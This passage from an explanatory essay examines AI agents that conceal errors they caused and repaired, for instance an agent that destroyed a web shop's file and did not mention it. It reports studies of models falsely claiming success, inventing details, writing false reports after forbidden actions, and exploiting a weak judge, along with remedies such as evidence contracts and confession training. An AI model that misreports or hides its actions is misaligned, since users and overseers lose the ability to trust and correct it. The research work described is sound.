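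Ordinary software can do part of this job. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched 355,942 logged actions for commands that are hard to reverse, such as hard resets and recursive deletions, and found 1,148 (0.3%), or about one for every five logged sessions. A program that detected such commands could alert users without sending them too many alerts, and it wouldn't depend on the agent's judgement. But many of the alerts would concern deletions the user had wanted, and the program would have missed the web shop error, because the agent destroyed the file with an ordinary write.

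### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, already calls for honesty about what the model did and didn't do and about any mistakes it made. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says a model that acts with some independence should limit the side effects of its actions and communicate honestly about them.

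An agent that followed either document closely would have told the developer about the lost file. But both documents are statements of intent, and they leave much to the model's judgement, including whether to mention an error it has already corrected. Only experiments can show how well models follow them, and the experiments so far have tested failures and broken rules, which are similar to repairs but not the same.

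### Asking for disclosure in the prompt

In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested whether instructions make reports more honest after a tool fails. Each of their 100 tasks gave a model a request and the record of a failed step, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test. The model wrote its reply under one of three sets of instructions. The baseline asked only for an accurate and helpful answer. A transparency instruction also forbade unsupported claims and asked the model to disclose the limitation. The third, an "evidence contract", required fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

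| | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success without support | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gave a useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

These figures cover 3,600 replies from six models. The plain instruction helped some models much more than others. It cut false claims of success from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the contract, no model's rate exceeded 2%.

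The improvement came mainly where users had pressed the model to give a definite answer or to hide the failure. For the first three models tested, false claims were already close to zero when the request was neutral. Every task contained a failure, so the experiment can't show whether the contract makes models too cautious when everything has worked.

The web shop's agent could fill in all four fields truthfully and still conceal its repair. It could give the working mail server as the status and the passing tests as the evidence, and if it believed its repair had succeeded, it would see no limitation to report. A contract for repairs would need a fifth field for errors the agent made and corrected, with "none" as a permitted answer. If the agent falsely wrote "none", software could at least check that claim against the log.

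The contract also doesn't work for every model. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tried a paraphrase of it on agents that had just taken a forbidden action. They regenerated each report from the same point with different requests, and a model judged whether the report contradicted the record of events. With the contract, false reports from Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, fell from 80% to 31%. With gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, they rose from 16% to 42%, because the format led it to claim it had followed the rules.

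Two simpler measures did little good. A general reminder to check the report against the actions taken increased the number of false reports. Fayyazi and colleagues also inserted the true list of actions just before the agent wrote its report. In cases where the agent had asked for permission only after acting, this lowered the rate of false reports from 80% to just 71%, so an agent can evidently write a false report even when it has been given an accurate record.

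In another set of episodes, the contract raised Muse's share of candid reports from 19% to 45% without clearly reducing the false ones. So the same wording can affect the same model differently in different situations. An agent that has broken a rule may also have more reason to misreport than one that has fixed a slip, so these episodes may be a harder test of a disclosure instruction than repairs would be. Still, a company that adds such an instruction should test it on the model it uses.

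Software could also ask the agent at the end of every task which errors it had caused and corrected, and pass the answer to the user, so she wouldn't have to suspect an error first. Xu and colleagues' agents answered well when questioned, but those questions named particular events. The failure of the general reminder suggests that a general question might not work as well.

### Training models to admit mistakes

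If ordinary training gives a model no reward for admitting an error, developers can add a separate reward for it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this approach. After giving its main answer, the model receives a further instruction to write a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

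A separate judge scores the model's confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. Willison (2026) quotes four of the OpenAI researchers, who compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can report its own misbehavior and still keep the reward it gained from it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken an instruction in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

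Almost all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is encouraging for silent repairs, because an agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. In another test, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

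Confessions might still miss a repair for two reasons. First, the model assesses whether its answer met its instructions, and after a successful repair it may have met all of them. The web shop's agent, for example, had to add a mail server and did. Developers would have to count "report any damage you caused, even if you fixed it" among the instructions. Second, a judge can check an admission more easily than a claim that there was nothing to admit. For repairs, developers could get around this by training on tasks whose logs show a corrected error, so that the judge knows what the confession should contain.

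A confession also doesn't correct the user's beliefs unless someone shows it to them. The model writes a confession when the software asks for one, and OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring models during training and use. OpenAI also says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and that a model may admit in a confession what it hid in its main answer. If the web shop's agent had written a perfect confession and the software had only filed it with the log, the developer would still have spent the evening moving her shop to another payment provider.
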